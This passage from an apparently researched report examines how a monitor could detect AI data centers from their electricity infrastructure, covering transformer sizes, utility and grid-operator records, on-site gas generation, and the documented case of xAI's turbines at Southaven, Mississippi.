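| Under 5 MW | Under 4,000 | Shared medium-voltage system | Little beyond the utility's own records |
| 5 to 20 MW | 4,000 to 15,000 | Medium voltage, sometimes with a dedicated substation | Usually no large transformer |
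| 20 to 100 MW | 15,000 to 76,000 | Often a dedicated substation | The substation, though its transformers may be below 100 MVA |
| Over 100 MW | Over 76,000 | Transmission line and substation | The line, the substation and often large transformers |

The largest AI data centers are well within the bottom row. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's data average about 157 MW of servers, or about 204 MW with cooling and other overhead. The fifth-largest, DayOne's site in Nusajaya, Malaysia, has 473 MW of servers, several times the load at which TNB requires 275 kV. The assumption behind watching the grid connection holds for sites like these, at least if they take power from the grid.

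A 10 MW cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would not need a large transformer. Duke, Dominion and TNB could all supply it at medium voltage. SMUD would want a substation, but its transformer would be 25 MVA at most. Between 20 and 100 MW, whether a monitor would detect the data center depends on whether the monitor watches substations or only sales of large transformers.

These boundaries are in megawatts, so more efficient chips increase the amount of computing that goes unseen. By Epoch AI's figures, the servers at Colossus 2 draw about 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.06 kW for the H100 servers that Newkirk and colleagues model. With 30 percent overhead, a 20 MW site with servers like those at Colossus 2 would have about 18,000 H100-equivalents.

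It is hard to say how much of the world's AI computing is at sites below 100 MW. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI thinks there are many such sites and that together they could have a significant amount of that computing.

### What the utility knows

Even a site without a large transformer has an electricity supplier. When a customer wants a 69 kV connection, SMUD asks for its transformer sizes, expected demand, monthly energy use and one-line diagram. A customer on the 12 kV system must get SMUD's approval for the connection point and the protective equipment. A monitor with the utilities' cooperation could therefore look for much smaller sites than a monitor that counted large transformers.

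The cutoff depends on which company's records the monitor uses. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025) defines a large load in Texas as a site with a peak demand of 75 MW or more, enough for about 57,000 H100s. ERCOT, which operates the grid in most of the state, counts all the facilities at a site together, even if they have separate connections. Its list of large loads would still leave out a 50 MW data center, even if the local utility had detailed records of it.

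A monitor using utility records must also work out what each load is. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a data center's demand is high and varies little between day and night, unlike that of most commercial buildings. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and chemical plants can have similar demand. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of about 75 MW. A steady load of 10 MW, or even 75 MW, is therefore only weak evidence of AI, though it is a reason to look at the building more closely.

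Faster measurements might narrow the list of candidate sites by letting a utility distinguish a large training run from a cryptocurrency mine. Newkirk and colleagues note that during training, a server's power draw can change by thousands of watts within milliseconds, and that all the servers working on a model tend to rise and fall together. Hourly meter readings average out these changes. However, Newkirk and colleagues discuss the fluctuations as an engineering problem and don't test whether they could be used to identify a site. The fluctuations would also be less useful for identifying sites that mainly run finished models.

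### Sites that generate their own power

Some developers generate power on site instead of waiting for the grid. Newkirk and colleagues report that the wait for a connection exceeds five years in some US regions. They also cite waits of four to seven years for new gas turbines, but a developer who finds generators sooner can open a site before its transmission connection is ready or run it without one.

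Such a site may never need to convert power from transmission voltage, because its generators produce medium voltage. Gas engines and smaller turbines often generate at around 13.8 kV. In the off-grid gas plants that Newkirk and colleagues model, the generators produce power at 13 to 19 kV, transformers raise it to 34.5 kV to carry it around the campus, and distribution transformers lower it to 480 volts at the data halls. A 30 MW generator needs a transformer of only about 35 MVA to raise its output to 34.5 kV.

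Inside the campus, the gas-powered design has the same electrical layout as the grid-connected one. The developer still has to buy medium-voltage switchgear and dozens of distribution transformers. On-site generation therefore weakens the case for watching the grid connection, but the suppliers of this equipment would know just as much as before.

Solar panels and batteries could change both. In one design that Newkirk and colleagues model, the site distributes direct current at ±10,000 volts and electronic converters lower the voltage at each hall, so it needs no conventional distribution transformers. When they count the value of opening sooner, some version of direct-current solar is the cheapest option in 85 percent of US locations, or 55 percent if gas plants become quicker to build. But these are model results, and developers have so far chosen gas for some of their biggest off-grid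 projects. A solar plant for 100,000 H100s would also cover several square kilometers, making it about the easiest kind of power plant to see from above.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The best-documented case of on-site generation is xAI, which SpaceX acquired in 2026 and now calls SpaceXAI. Its first large data center, Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, was supposed to run on leased gas turbines instead of grid power. According to a CNBC documentary summarized in *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026), the plan failed because the data center's load was damaging the turbines. The company then got a larger grid connection from the Tennessee Valley Authority and kept gas units and batteries as backup.

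This account is secondhand, but the engineering is plausible. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 eight-GPU servers. If each server changed its draw by 3 kW at the same moment, the load would jump by about 37 MW, more than the full output of many small turbines. Sites that train large models may therefore eventually want a grid connection for technical reasons, although batteries can absorb some of the fluctuation. A monitor watching for grid connections would find such a site, but perhaps long after it opened.

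Colossus 2 has relied on its own turbines on a much larger scale. Gaffney explains in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that the grid couldn't deliver enough electricity on the company's schedule. The company installed portable turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from the Memphis data center. Earthjustice's *60-Day Notice of Intent to Sue* dates the start of installation to August 1, 2025. Mississippi's regulators held that portable equipment could run for up to a year without air permits, so the usual permit paperwork did not cover these turbines.

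Outsiders still found the turbines. 404 Media reported that Epoch AI had used images of the turbines and a battery facility, along with Elon Musk's posts, to conclude that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were operating. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026), published in February 2026, includes thermal images that show which turbines were hot and therefore running. The federal Environmental Protection Agency had reiterated in January that such turbines need permits.

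Learning how many there were took longer.

| When | Source | Temporary turbines at Southaven |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Thermal drone images | More than a dozen running |
| April 2026 | Lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organization | 27 |
| Mid-July 2026 | Emails from regulators | 59 |
| Later in July 2026 | State regulators' count | 69 |

The lawsuit's figure comes from Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) is the source for the emails. Gaffney gives the final count and a capacity of about 1,775 MW, and says that count was more than double what the company had acknowledged. Some of the increase probably reflects new deliveries. But at the fleet's average of 26 MW per turbine, a July estimate based on the earlier figure of 27 turbines would have been about 700 MW, less than half the actual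 capacity.

Even the right count is only a loose guide to the data center's size. Epoch AI estimated server power at Colossus 2 at 946 MW in late November and says that overhead usually adds 20 to 50 percent, for a total of about 1,140 to 1,420 MW. The July turbine capacity was 25 to 56 percent higher than this total. Some excess is expected because a plant without a strong grid connection needs spare generators.

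The permanent plant left a clearer record. The Mississippi Permit Board approved its 41 gas turbines at a public meeting on March 10, 2026, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI's Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines*. E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* puts their output at 1.2 gigawatts, which SpaceX's president called the supercomputer's "primary source" of power. A monitor could have learned the site's location, number of turbines and approximate size from this permit, without any information from a transformer maker. Nguyen (2026), *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, reports that the company agreed in July to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027.

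A plant this size may need large transformers even without a grid connection. At 34.5 kV, sending 1,775 MW across the state line would take about 50 circuits of 600 amperes each, so the company very likely uses a higher voltage. If so, it had to buy transformers to raise the voltage in Mississippi and lower it in Tennessee, and reports from the makers of large transformers might have revealed the project even if a search of new grid connections did not.

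Epoch AI also used air permits, along with land use maps and images of cooling equipment, to estimate the capacity of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio. Air permits are likely to be much less useful for small clusters. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 13 MW, which one small turbine or a few gas engines can produce, and many factories, hospitals and universities have power plants of that size.

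Southaven also had neighbors who could hear the turbines, lawyers who could sue, and reporters who could fly a drone over the site. A monitor couldn't rely on any of these in a country that restricts the press and the courts. Satellites could still detect a gigawatt of turbines there, but the turbine count would probably be less certain without the regulators' records.

The turbines may also become a less reliable guide to the load of any one data center. Musk has announced two more data centers at the Southaven site, according to Harress (2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*). If they share a power plant with Colossus 2, the plant's capacity will limit only the combined load of all three, and a monitor will need other evidence, such as cooling equipment or deliveries of distribution transformers, to estimate each one's share.
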